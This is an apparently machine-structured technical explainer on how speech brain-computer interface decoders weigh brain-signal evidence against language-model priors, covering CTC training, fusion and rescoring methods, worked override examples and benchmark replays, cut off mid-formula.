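# Large language models in brain-computer interface decoders: accuracy, delay and the risk of overriding the user's brain signal

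## How a brain-to-text decoder works and where a language model enters it

A speech brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity while a person tries to speak and turns it into text or a synthetic voice. Its users are people who have lost intelligible speech, for instance through a brainstem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. In many of them, the motor cortex still produces commands for the lips, tongue and larynx, but damage between the cortex and the muscles disrupts those commands. Electrodes in or on the cortex can still pick them up.

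The recordings are noisy and are rarely enough on their own to identify the sentence the person had in mind. Nearly all brain-to-text systems therefore contain a language model, a program that gives each sequence of words a probability learned from ordinary text. The system combines the neural evidence (what the recorded activity indicates) with the language prior (what people tend to say). The prior corrects many mistakes, but it can also cause an override, in which the output shifts towards a common sentence and away from the unusual one the person attempted.

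### From electrodes to text on a screen

Much of what researchers know about these decoders comes from two people with ALS, T12 and T15, who joined BrainGate2, a US clinical trial of electrodes implanted in the brain. T12 can still move her face a little and make sounds, but listeners cannot understand her. T15, who enrolled in 2023 at age 45, is paralysed, and only practised listeners can follow his speech.

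*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that decodes T15's attempts to speak. If he tried to say "their ice cream melted", an invented example, four small arrays in his speech motor cortex would record the signal. The arrays hold 256 electrodes, close enough to neurons to register their firing. A computer samples each electrode 30,000 times a second and reduces each 20-millisecond bin of samples to two numbers. The first is how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which happens when a nearby neuron fires, and the second is how much power the signal had in the frequency range of such firing. Together, the electrodes produce 512 numbers fifty times a second.

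A network called the neural decoder then turns those numbers into probabilities of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs 41 probabilities: one for each of 39 English phonemes, one for the silence between words, and one for a "blank" that the training method requires.

A search program then looks for word sequences that fit the phoneme probabilities, using a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words, and T15 sees the current best guess grow on the screen. When he stops trying to speak, the system recomputes the phoneme probabilities for the whole sentence, repeats the search with a larger model of word sequences, and uses a large language model (LLM) to re-rank the candidates. The top-ranked candidate becomes the final text, which T15 can correct, rate for accuracy, or play aloud in a voice modelled on his own. Engineers call a system with separate stages like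 these a cascaded decoder.

The vocabulary is already a language prior, because a word missing from it has zero probability, however clear the brain signal. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), T15 could get around this by using an eye tracker to spell a word that the decoder had failed to predict, such as an unusual name.

Other teams lay a grid of electrodes on the surface of the cortex, a technique called electrocorticography. According to *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a surface grid covers more of the cortex and does less damage to tissue than arrays that penetrate the cortex, but penetrating arrays record the firing of neurons in finer detail. Decoders that use either kind of electrode can go from phonemes to words in the same way.

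### Training without knowing when each sound was attempted

To train the neural decoder, researchers need recordings labeled with the right answer, but they know only which phonemes the participant attempted, not when. The participant attempts a sentence shown on a screen, and a pronouncing dictionary converts that sentence into phonemes. With ordinary audio, someone could mark where each sound begins, though at great expense. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) points out that T12 cannot speak intelligibly, so there is no ground truth for when she attempts each phoneme.

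The usual answer is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method from speech recognition that Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains in detail. At every time step the network gives a probability to each label, and a label is either a phoneme or the blank. A fixed rule converts a string of labels into a string of phonemes: merge neighbouring labels that are the same, then delete the blanks. The word "ice" has two phonemes, written AY and S. Over six time steps, "AY AY blank S S S" reduces to AY S, and so does "blank AY blank blank S blank". Each such string is one possible alignment of the word with the recording. CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them:

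$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A \to Y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the recorded activity, $Y$ the phoneme sequence, $A$ any label string that reduces to $Y$, and $a_t$ the label at step $t$. Training raises this sum for the correct phonemes without anyone having to specify the true alignment. The number of alignments can be enormous (Hannun gives almost $10^{40}$ for 100 time steps and an output of 50 symbols), but an algorithm keeps the calculation short by merging partial alignments that reach the same output at the same time step.

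The blank lets the network add nothing at a given step. This is often necessary because, at the 32 or so words a minute that T15 managed in his first months, each phoneme spans about five or six steps. The blank also keeps real repeats from being merged. In Hannun's example, "hello", a blank must stand between the two l's, or merging would leave "helo". The blank differs from the silence label, which is a real output and marks the end of a word.

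CTC treats the label at each step as independent of the labels at other steps, given the recording. This is a poor assumption about language, and Hannun notes that networks trained with it learn much less about likely sequences than models without it. But it lets engineers attach a separate language model and swap it for another without retraining the network. In a speech BCI, this keeps most of the language prior in a separate component, where researchers can change it and measure the effect. The separation is probably not perfect, because the network trains on English sentences and can absorb some common sound patterns through the context it uses.

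### Why phonemes are not yet words

Even if the neural decoder gets every sound of "their ice cream melted" right, the words are still ambiguous. The first three phonemes, DH EH R, could be "their", "there" or "they're". The next six, AY S K R IY M, could be "ice cream" or "I scream", because fluent speakers do not reliably pause between words. In practice, the decoder will also get some sounds wrong. In both T12 and T15, the errors were mostly between phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways. For example, M and N are both nasal sounds and have correlated neural patterns in T12, and replacing the M with an N gives "I screen".

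A decoder that picks the most common spelling as soon as each word ends will get some homophones wrong. Feghhi, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example "They're happy" in *LightBeam*. Such a decoder can never produce this sentence, because "there" is more common than "they're". Their own decoder keeps up to three spellings for every candidate and uses later words to choose among them.

Small phoneme errors also add up within words. The decoder in *iPhoneme* (2026) got 7.86% of phonemes wrong on T15's recordings. If errors were independent, a word of 4.5 phonemes would be decoded correctly with probability $(1-0.0786)^{4.5}$, or about 69%. The measured figure was 73%, so more than a quarter of the words were wrong.

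### Word counts, large language models and an older idea

The simpler kind of language model works by counting. An n-gram model predicts a word from the $n-1$ words before it, using the frequencies of short sequences in a large body of text. For a three-word model, or trigram:

$$P(\text{cream} \mid \text{their ice}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{their ice cream})}{\text{count}(\text{their ice})}$$

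T12's first decoder used a trigram model, which is based on three-word sequences, and later systems mostly use sequences of four or five words. A sequence that never occurs in the training text would get a probability of zero, so builders blend in the counts of shorter sequences, a technique called smoothing.

An LLM is a neural network, often with billions of adjustable parameters, that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It can take all the preceding words into account. In "the freezer broke last night and by noon their ice cream melted", a five-word model scores "melted" from "noon their ice cream" alone, whereas an LLM can also use "freezer".

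That reach takes more computing time. An n-gram score is a look-up fast enough to repeat for every candidate word, while an LLM needs a full pass through its network for every candidate sentence. Both models return a probability for a piece of text, so a decoder can use either or both. Neither has information about what the user is trying to say at that moment unless someone supplies the earlier conversation.

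Language priors in BCIs are much older than LLMs. In the classic P300 speller, a person watches a grid of letters whose rows and columns flash in random order, and electrodes on the scalp detect a characteristic response about 300 milliseconds after the wanted letter lights up. The signal is so weak that the system has to average over several rounds of flashes. *Language Model Applications to Spelling with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Mora-Cortes, Manyakov et al., 2014) quotes a proposal by Donchin and coworkers in 2000 to exploit the sequential structure of English. Builders later added word completion, the nine-key text entry of old mobile phones, and letter statistics inside the classifier. For example, a response that looks like "T" after "WH" is almost certainly a misreading, because no English word starts that way. *Towards Predictive Communication* (Carìa, 2025) reports that a nine-key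 speller cut the average time per word from 3.47 minutes to 1.67. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* (Parthasarathy, Soetedjo et al., 2026) describes simulations on recordings from 78 healthy volunteers. With a classifier fitted to each person, LLM word suggestions raised typing speed by up to about 45%. Several of the models came within 5% of a hypothetical perfect word predictor, so a better language model would improve that kind of speller very little.

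### Four places for a language model

The oldest place for a language model in a speech decoder is inside the search. The baseline program for T12's and T15's data compiles the pronouncing dictionary and a five-word n-gram model into one large graph, in which each path represents a sentence. A beam search moves through the graph as the phoneme probabilities arrive. It extends the partial sentences, scores each on both the neural evidence and the language model, and permanently drops all but the best. Feghhi and colleagues put the memory this takes at about 320 gigabytes, and an LLM cannot be compiled into such a graph. Their alternative needs only about 10 gigabytes. It runs a small n-gram model during the search and, roughly once per second of recording, replaces its scores with those of a one-billion-parameter LLM, Llama 3.2.

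LLMs were first used in these decoders to rescore candidate sentences after the search. When the sentence is over, the baseline program takes the 100 best candidates from the search and has OPT, an LLM with 6.7 billion parameters, score each one. It combines these scores with the n-gram and neural scores and picks the candidate with the highest total. The LLM can only reorder the list, so it cannot recover "their ice cream melted" if the search has already dropped it.

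An LLM can also merge the output of several decoders. Willett, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24*, report that all three top entrants in a 2024 competition did this. The winning team trained ten neural decoders independently, ran each one's output through search and rescoring, and gave the ten resulting sentences, along with the decoded phonemes, to a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to produce one final sentence. The share of wrong words fell from about 8.1% with a single decoder to 5.8%. Some of that gain came from having ten networks that made different mistakes, rather than from the LLM. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) extended the method, using 29 encoders for T15's data and GPT-4 to merge their output.

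An LLM that merges the decoders' candidate sentences can write one that none of them proposed, so its output may follow the brain signal less closely. The third-placed team found that before fine-tuning, unwanted preambles and hallucinated text were the largest source of word errors. They got better results by telling the model to choose the most accurate transcript, although it could still compose new ones. For a related reason, the winners also gave GPT-3.5 the phonemes, so that it could check the candidates against the original neural output.

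Finally, the language model can write the text directly. Engineers train a component to convert neural activity into the numerical format an LLM uses internally for words, and the LLM generates the sentence from that. A single trainable network of this kind is called an end-to-end decoder. It needs no list of candidates or separate search, so no stage clearly shows which words the brain signal favoured before the language model influenced the output.

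### Counting errors

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) gives it as

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the fewest word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn one sentence into the other, and $N$ is the number of words in the intended sentence. The phoneme error rate and the character error rate apply the same count to sounds and to letters.

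A decoder's error rate depends on the unit being counted. Suppose the user tries to say "their ice cream melted" and the screen shows "there I scream melted". Three of the four intended words are wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 75%. The phoneme error rate is 0%, with no errors in 15 phonemes, because the two sentences sound alike. The character error rate is 23%, because turning one sentence into the other takes five edits out of 22 characters, counting spaces and ignoring capitals.

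Researchers use the phoneme error rate to judge the neural decoder alone, normally calculating it from the network's top choice at each step, before any language model has acted. They use the word error rate (WER) to judge the whole system. In T12's first real-time tests, Willett, Kunz and colleagues measured a phoneme error rate of 19.7% with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 21.4% with a 50-word vocabulary. Although these rates were about the same, the WER was 23.8% with the larger vocabulary and 9.1% with the smaller one. Most of that gap must come from the smaller vocabulary and the simpler sentences that went with it.

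The organisers of the 2024 competition routinely saw networks with fewer phoneme errors produce more word errors once they added the language model. A plausible reason is that the search uses the probabilities of all the candidate phonemes, while the phoneme error rate ignores the second and third choices.

Studies of decoders that spell out text often report a character error rate. In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, the participant silently attempted code words such as "alpha" for "a", and the system reached a median character error rate of 6.13% with a 1,152-word vocabulary. That figure is not comparable with a word error rate, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong.

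Most researchers calculate word error rate (WER) by pooling the errors over all test sentences and dividing by the total number of words in those sentences, so that very short sentences do not count for too much. No version of the measure accounts for meaning, so omitting "the" counts the same as omitting "not".

### The two benchmarks

Both public test sets consist of prompted sentences, because counting errors requires knowing what the person meant to say. The labels of the test portion are hidden, and teams submit their output for scoring. Feghhi and colleagues describe the contents as follows.

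| | Brain-to-Text '24 | Brain-to-Text '25 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | T12 | T15 |
| Electrodes used | 128 | 256 |
| Recording period | 25 sessions over 4 months | 45 sessions over 20 months |
| Training sentences | 8,800 | 8,072 |
| Validation sentences | 880 | 1,426 |
| Hidden test sentences | 1,200 | 1,450 |
| Source of the sentences | Switchboard telephone conversations | Mostly Switchboard, with frequent words, web text, standard test sentences and random words |

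T12 also had 256 electrodes, but half of them lay in Broca's area, where Willett, Kunz and colleagues found almost no information about speech production. According to *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026), the T12 set contains voiced attempts at about 62 words per minute, and the T15 set mixes voiced and silent attempts. The '25 benchmark has separate scores for the public and private parts of its test set. Both benchmarks remain in use. *MAS-BIT* (2026), for example, trains one model on data from both participants and reports results on both hidden sets.

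Scores from T12 and T15 differ for reasons unrelated to language models, such as the number of electrodes and the speed of speech, so comparisons between decoders are informative only when they use the same person's data. The choice of sentences also affects scores. Telephone conversation is close to the ordinary English on which language models train, and several teams fine-tune theirs on the benchmark's own training sentences, both of which favour the language model's prior. Only 79 sentences in the '25 set, all outside the training portion, are random strings of words, where expectations about what people usually say don't help.

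## How neural and linguistic scores are combined

A decoder that uses both neural evidence and a language prior needs a rule for weighing them. Brain-to-text decoders use a rule from speech recognition, which multiplies one of two scores by a weight and adds it to the other.

### From Bayes' rule to a weighted sum

Let $W$ be a candidate sentence and $X$ the recorded brain activity. The aim is to find the sentence that is most probable given the recording, and Bayes' rule gives that probability as

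$$P(W \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(X)}$$

Here $P(X \mid W)$ is how likely the recording would be if the person had attempted $W$, and $P(W)$ is the language prior. $P(X)$ is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect which one wins. Van Leeuwen and van Doremalen (2016), in *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the same rule for ordinary speech, with sound in place of brain activity. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and engineers then multiply the language term by a weight, β:

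$$\text{score}(W) = \log P(X \mid W) + \beta \log P(W)$$

At β = 0, the language model has no influence. At β = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and above 1 it gives the prior more weight than Bayes' rule does.

The formula needs the probability of the recording given the phonemes, but a network trained with CTC outputs the probability of the phonemes given the recording. That output already reflects how common each label was in training, so adding a language model would count the frequency of common sounds twice. Dividing out the training frequencies corrects this. The simplest method in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC* (2025) averages the network's output over all training recordings to get a prior for each label, then divides every new output by that prior raised to an adjustable power. The baseline decoder for T12 and T15 uses a cruder correction. According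 to the settings that Feghhi and colleagues list, it penalises only the blank, dividing its probability by 7 for T12 and 90 for T15.

### Why β is not simply 1

Bayes' rule assumes that both scores are true probabilities, but the neural score usually isn't. To score a sentence, a decoder adds up the log-scores of all the time steps as if each step were independent evidence. Neighbouring steps largely repeat each other, so the sum overstates the neural evidence.

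Van Leeuwen and van Doremalen measured this effect on recordings of people reading newspaper text. Their network's scores for single time steps were well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. When they added the log-scores over a phoneme, they had to multiply the total by about 0.16 to restore calibration. When they averaged the log-scores instead, the best multiplier was close to 1. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* reports a matching result for whole sentences, with a best multiplier of 1 for the language model and less than 1 for the sound.

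Shrinking the neural score has the same effect as enlarging the language score, because only the ratio of the two weights affects which sentence is chosen, as *Automatic Learning of Subword Dependent Model Scales* (2021) points out. A β above 1 may therefore only correct for an inflated neural score. The baseline settings for T12 and T15 give a β of about 2 and 3, but this does not mean that those decoders rely on the language model two or three times as much as on the brain signal. If β is too small, an overconfident signal-decoding model outweighs the language model, a risk that *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes in speech recognition.

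A higher weight β also favours shorter sentences and tends to make the decoder omit words, because each extra word lowers a sentence's probability under the language model. For this reason, *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (2020) recommends tuning β together with a separate length factor. Feghhi and colleagues add a fixed bonus for every phoneme and every word.

Since β has to make up for several faults at once, engineers find it by trial. They try many values when decoding sentences whose wording they know, and keep the one that gives the fewest errors. *Language model fusion for streaming end to end speech recognition* (2021) notes that performance is sensitive to this value.

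### A worked example of an override

Suppose a user attempts the sentence "I thought she was wry", and the decoder has to choose between "wry" and "right", which differ only in the final T. The numbers that follow are invented, and the example assumes that the neural odds are calibrated. The brain signal shows little sign of a T and favours "wry" by 20 to 1. The language model favours "right" by 1,000 to 1, because people write "she was right" far more often. The rest of the sentence is the same for both candidates and cancels out, leaving

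$$\text{score(wry)} - \text{score(right)} = \ln 20 - \beta \ln 1000 \approx 3.00 - 6.91\,\beta$$

The difference reaches zero at β = ln 20 / ln 1000 ≈ 0.43. Above that value, the decoder outputs "right".

| β | Combined odds | Output | Probability given to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 for "wry" | wry | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 to 1 for "wry" | wry | 72% |
| 0.43 | Even | Tie | 50% |
| 1 | 50 to 1 for "right" | right | 98% |

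At β = 1, the system is 98% sure of a word the user did not mean.

In general, the combined odds equal the neural odds multiplied by the language odds raised to the power β. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal Under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, state this rule and show that for a prior to reverse a choice, β times its log-odds must exceed the lead that the neural evidence gave the other candidate. They studied magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, in people listening to speech. The algebra is the same for any decoder that adds the two scores.

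The 98% is correct if both sets of odds are accurate. Out of 100 occasions with exactly this evidence, the user would then have meant "right" on 98, so a decoder that always chose "right" would make the fewest errors. It would override the user on the other two. But the language model's odds describe what people in general write, and they are too low on "wry" for a user who writes that word more often than most. For that user, even β = 1 gives the prior too much influence.

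A language model's effect on the choice between words that the signal could confuse depends on the ratio of their probabilities, so a model that is better on average can still cause more overrides. *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models* illustrates this with a spoken "bar" that sounds about equally like "are". If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.4 and "bar" 0.3, the recognizer picks the wrong word. If another model gives them 0.1 and 0.2, the recognizer picks the right one, even though the probability of "bar" is lower than in the first model.

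### The same formula correcting a mistake

Suppose the user attempts "their ice cream melted" and the neural decoder mistakes the M in "cream" for an N, with odds of 3 to 1 for the N. The best match for the sounds is then "their I screen melted", which is nonsense. If the language model rates the real sentence a million times more probable (again an invented figure), the real sentence gets the higher combined score at any β above ln 3 / ln 1,000,000, or about 0.08. At β = 0.3, the combined odds are about 21 to 1 for the real sentence. Willett, Kunz and colleagues often saw this in T12's decoding, where the network got a phoneme wrong and the language model still led to the right word.

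A β of 0.3 gives the correct word in both examples, but no value of β can always do so. Suppose the user had meant "right" but the T had barely registered, so that the signal again favoured "wry" by 20 to 1. The scores would be identical to those in the first example, so the decoder could not distinguish the two cases. A β of 0.3 would now give the wrong word and a β of 1 the correct one. Raising β therefore leads to more repairs but also more overrides.

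Zhang and Liu tested a decoder that had to identify which of 1,464 audio segments a volunteer had just heard. To calculate the change in accuracy, they subtracted the number of right answers that the language model's prior spoiled from the number of wrong answers that it corrected, then divided by the number of trials. A large gain can therefore include a fair number of spoiled answers. When the language model saw the true preceding words, accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points at a prior weight of 0.5 but by only 9.2 points at a weight of 1. When it had to work from the decoder's own guesses at those words, as it must in daily use because the true words are unavailable, accuracy rose by 1.25 points at a weight of 0.15 and fell by 0.7 points at a weight of 0.5.

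### Four ways to apply the language score

No decoder can use the formula to score every possible sentence. The stage at which the decoder applies the language model determines which sentences are left to score.

| Mechanism | When the language model acts | What the system can output | What it cannot output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow fusion | Throughout the search | Any sequence of vocabulary words that survives the search | Words outside the vocabulary; sentences dropped along the way |
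| Delayed fusion | At intervals during the search | The same, with an LLM able to rescue weak candidates at each interval | Words outside the vocabulary; sentences dropped before the LLM scores them |
| Rescoring | Once, after the search | Any sentence on the finished list | Any sentence missing from the list |
| Free rewriting | After the search, by writing new text | Any text an LLM can write | Nothing is excluded, including words without neural evidence |

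**Shallow fusion** adds β times the language model's log-probability to a candidate's score each time the search extends a partial sentence. Feghhi and colleagues do this with an n-gram model whenever a candidate reaches the end of a word. Their search keeps up to 1,000 candidates for T12 and 900 for T15, and gives a score of minus infinity to any string of phonemes that cannot begin a vocabulary word. It also drops candidates whose scores fall too far below the best one. The language model can therefore override the brain signal partway through a sentence, because the search may drop a candidate containing a rare word before it reaches the later words that would have made the rare word plausible.

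LLMs are poorly suited to this scheme. In speech recognition, running an LLM every time the search extends a candidate takes too much computing, and an LLM splits text into different units from the recogniser's (Hori, Kocour and colleagues, 2025). *Delayed Fusion*, the same paper, introduced **delayed fusion**, in which the search first extends its candidates and discards the weak ones. The LLM then scores the remaining candidates only when they end in complete words. With the same three-billion-parameter LLM, delayed fusion was 2.2 times as fast as shallow fusion in one type of search and about equally accurate.

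Feghhi and colleagues adapted the method to brain signals. At each interval, their decoder swaps a candidate's n-gram score for an LLM score, which changes its total $S$ as follows:

$$S \leftarrow S + \phi \log P_{\text{LLM}} - \omega \log P_{\text{n-gram}}$$

φ and ω are the weights of the two models. The subtraction keeps the decoder from counting two language priors for the same words, but it can make the text on the screen jump when the two models' scores differ greatly. Between intervals, whether the decoder keeps a candidate depends on the n-gram model alone, so longer intervals save computation but risk losing good candidates. If the decoder applies the LLM only at the end of the sentence, delayed fusion becomes rescoring, which Hori and colleagues treat as a special case.

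Researchers measure the most that **rescoring** could reduce errors by picking the sentence on each list that is closest to the correct transcript, then calculating the word error rate of those picks. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, did this for a speech recogniser with an error rate of 6.0% on a set of difficult recordings. Picking the best of 16 candidates each time would have lowered the rate to 4.4%, and the best of 128 to 3.5%. Eleven ways of re-ranking the candidates without a language model produced no significant improvement. Adding a language model did significantly reduce errors, but only by about half a percentage point on a similar set of recordings.

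*Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (Cinà, 2026) reports the limit on rescoring accuracy for T15. The search produced up to 100 candidates for each of 1,397 sentences, and the true sentence was on the list 89% of the time. No rescorer could have got the remaining 150 or so sentences fully right, and choosing the best candidate from every list would still have left a word error rate of 2.5%. Even when the right sentence is on the list, it may not be chosen. In brain recordings made from outside the skull, *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) found that the decoder and language model often recovered enough for a good sentence, but the scoring rule did not always rank the candidates correctly.

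Cinà's rescoring formula differs slightly from the one above because it rescales the decoder's scores and the language model's scores to the same spread within each list before mixing them. This makes it easy to compare language models whose scores have different ranges. But a list with a clear favourite and a list of near-ties end up with the same spread, so the formula discards some information about the strength of the neural evidence.

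**Free rewriting**, in which an LLM merges several decoders' sentences into a new one, has no β. The LLM can supply a name outside the search vocabulary. But plain text omits the odds behind each word, so a word that the signal favoured by 20 to 1 looks the same as one it favoured by 2 to 1. The LLM can distinguish them only by how many candidate sentences contain each word. Adding the decoded phonemes to the input, as in the winning 2024 entry that Willett, Li and colleagues describe, gives the LLM more evidence, but no term in a formula penalises a word that the neural evidence does not support.

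Engineers can also restrict which words the language model ranks. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) used the neural decoder to select a small number of words at each position, ten in their main test, and had the language model rank only those. Even with all the weight on the language model, the output had to be one of the neural decoder's top candidates.

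### Why better neural evidence needs less help

If neural scores were perfectly calibrated, the best β would be 1 regardless of recording quality, because a clearer signal would produce larger odds. For example, if the signal favored "wry" by 2,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, the intended word would win at β = 1.

Real scores do not reflect their own reliability this accurately, which is why the best β should fall as decoders improve. A weak decoder is often confident and wrong, and a high β reduces the resulting errors. As the decoder's confidence becomes more reliable, there is less to correct, and the same β starts to override good evidence. The effect should be strongest in systems that rescale their scores, because β is then the main way to account for the signal's overall reliability.

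Maghsoudi and colleagues tested this with 13 volunteers who listened to two short poems and also imagined them. The decoder alone identified 14% of words from listening and 7% from imagining. Adding a language model improved accuracy in both conditions, as long as its weight was not too high. Both the best weight and the relative gain were higher for imagined speech. The small closed vocabulary and known word boundaries made the test easier in some respects, so the results support the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size in a speech BCI.

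Speech recognition offers an older and larger comparison. *End-to-end ASR* (2019) reports the best n-gram weights for CTC networks trained on 960 hours of transcribed audio, and for networks that also had about 54,000 hours of audio with machine-made transcripts. With the extra audio, the best weight on clean recordings fell from between 0.8 and 1.4 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The best weights on difficult recordings were higher, but they also fell. This was partly because a language model had helped to make the extra transcripts. The networks learned some of what it knew, which left less for a separate language model to add. The networks trained with the extra audio also recognized the sounds better, since they made fewer errors even on recordings with the words in shuffled order, where knowledge of likely sentences is of little use.

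A β tuned on one set of recordings may therefore be wrong for another. If a user's signal deteriorates over the months, the old β will be too low, and if a better network replaces the current one, the old β will probably be too high. The signal is also clearer for some words in a sentence than for others, and Maghsoudi and colleagues suggest adapting the language model's influence to the reliability of the neural predictions.

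### The override zone

For two competing candidates, an override happens when the signal favours the intended one, but by too little:

$$0 < \ln(\text{neural odds for the intended words}) < \beta \,\ln(\text{language odds for the rival})$$

In the invented example, "wry" is inside this zone at β = 1 and outside it at β = 0.3. The formula gives the exact boundary, but not how many of a real user's sentences fall inside it. That depends on how often the person says things to which a language model assigns low probability, and on how clear the brain signal is for those words. Word probability and signal clarity could be related, for instance if people take more care over an unusual name.

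Engineers choose the β that gives the fewest errors on their test sentences. If most of those sentences are ordinary telephone conversation, a high β will correct many common phrases, and there will be few rare ones for it to spoil. The same β could work badly for someone who wants to talk about chemistry or make puns. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) observes that the fluency a language model adds is useful when its predictions match the intended message, and proposes letting the user directly edit and confirm the text when they conflict. To find out how common such conflicts are, researchers have to know what the person meant to say and keep the neural score separate from the language score.

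## Replaying recorded brain signals with different language models

In recorded sessions, the researchers chose the sentences, so they know what the participant meant to say, and they saved the brain activity for each one. They can decode the same recording repeatedly, even years later, and change only the language model between runs. If the neural decoder's phoneme probabilities stay the same, any difference in word error rate comes from the language model.

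Replaying recordings takes few resources and is fairly precise, because every version of the decoder decodes the same thousand or so sentences. But a recording cannot show how the user would have reacted to a different decoder's output. T12 watched the words form on the screen during her live tests, and a person who sees a wrong word may slow down, try again or pick an easier word. The word error rate from a replay is also a net figure, so it does not show how many correct words a new language model replaced with wrong ones.

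Some early replays tested the effect of vocabulary size. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* describes offline simulations with a vocabulary of more than 9,000 words instead of 1,152. The median character error rate was 8.23%, compared with 6.13% for the smaller vocabulary. Willett, Kunz and colleagues re-decoded T12's attempts at sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, using progressively larger vocabularies. Accuracy was much higher only with vocabularies of about 50 to 100 words, and the error rate levelled off at around 1,000 words. A medium-sized vocabulary would therefore have excluded many words T12 might want to use, with almost no improvement in accuracy.

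### What changed between 23.8% and 17.4%

The best-known replay comes from the same study. Replaying T12's recordings with what the researchers call an improved language model lowered the word error rate from 23.8%, measured live, to 17.4%. The neural decoder's output did not change, so its phoneme error rate stayed the same.

This 6.4-point fall is the combined effect of several language model changes, though Cinà describes it as the result of rescoring with an LLM. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*, which follows the same procedure, describes the offline version. A 5-gram model replaces the live decoder's trigram in the search, a fuller version of that 5-gram model rescores the results, and an LLM, OPT, then rescores the best candidates, with OPT and the 5-gram model each given half of the language weight.

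Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models*, tested the language models' contributions separately, using their own neural decoder for T12. The 5-gram model, which uses longer word sequences, produced better candidates than the trigram, and leaving out the LLM, OPT, made the final text significantly worse.

Willett, Kunz and colleagues also ran a replay that kept the improved language model but used test sentences T12 had attempted closer in time to the training sentences, so her brain signals had drifted less in between. The word error rate fell further, from 17.4% to 11.8%, a reduction almost as large as the one from improving the language model.

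### Merging the output of several decoders

The 2024 contest on T12's data was a replay on a larger scale, but entrants could also change the neural decoder. The baseline had a word error rate of 9.7% and the winner 5.8%. Willett, Li and colleagues conclude that the largest gain came from training several neural decoders and having a fine-tuned LLM merge their sentences.

The third-placed team introduced the idea of using a language model to merge the output of several decoders. It trained copies of the baseline network that differed only in their random starting values, and each copy got about 14.6% of words wrong. Merging the sentences from ten copies with GPT-3.5 lowered this to 13.7%. After fine-tuning, the method got 8.9% of words wrong on the hidden contest sentences. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole drop, because the 14.6% and 13.7% figures seem to come from a different portion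 of the data, on which other decoders also make many more errors.

The second-placed team ran a smaller test that isolated the LLM's effect more clearly. It used Llama 2, a chat model with seven billion parameters, to score the finished sentences from two networks with error rates of 8.89% and 9.16%. Taking the higher-scoring sentence each time lowered the error rate to 8.26%, about 0.6 points below the better network, even though the LLM could only choose between the two sentences. The fourth-placed team did not add an LLM. It reached 9.22% by changing how it trained the baseline network, and after the contest it reached 8.00% with a further change to the network.

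Li and colleagues describe the winning entry in detail. Their abstract compares its 5.77% error rate with the previous leader's 8.93%, but that leader was the third-placed team's system, which used a different neural decoder, so the steps within their own system are more informative. Their version of the baseline had an error rate of 9.46%. They then trained the neural decoder to recognise transitions between pairs of sounds, because the brain activity for a sound depends on the sound before it, and added up the results to get probabilities for single phonemes. This lowered the rate to 8.06%. Using GPT-3.5 to merge the outputs of ten such decoders, with 25 worked examples in the prompt, lowered it to 7.29%, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on all the training examples lowered it to 5.77%.

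The neural decoder contributed 1.4 points of the total 3.7-point gain, and the merging contributed 2.3. Li and colleagues did not compare the merging with a majority vote among the ten sentences, which would have shown how much of the merging gain needed an LLM.

With the same LLM and the same kind of input, fine-tuning accounted for about two thirds of the gain from merging. Li and colleagues say fine-tuning teaches the model the typical mistakes of these particular networks. It probably also teaches the model what the benchmark's sentences are like. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, a much newer open model, did about as well as GPT-3.5 when given only examples (7.38%) but gained less from fine-tuning (6.85%).

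### Identical candidates, different rescorers

Cinà's replay of T15's recordings changes only the rescorer, whereas in the contest the neural decoders and the LLMs changed together. Cinà saved the candidate lists produced by the published neural network and a trigram search, then gave the same lists to every rescorer. The replay used 419 sentences for tuning and 978 for testing.

Two of the rescorers were general LLMs, OPT-6.7b and the newer Qwen2.5-7B. Each scored one candidate at a time by how probable it was as English, adjusted for length. The other main rescorer was Jev, a commercial decision model that runs on its provider's servers. A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each. Jev received the whole list of candidates at once.

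The final score of a candidate was

$$(1-\alpha)\; z(\lambda a + g) \;+\; \alpha\; z(r)$$

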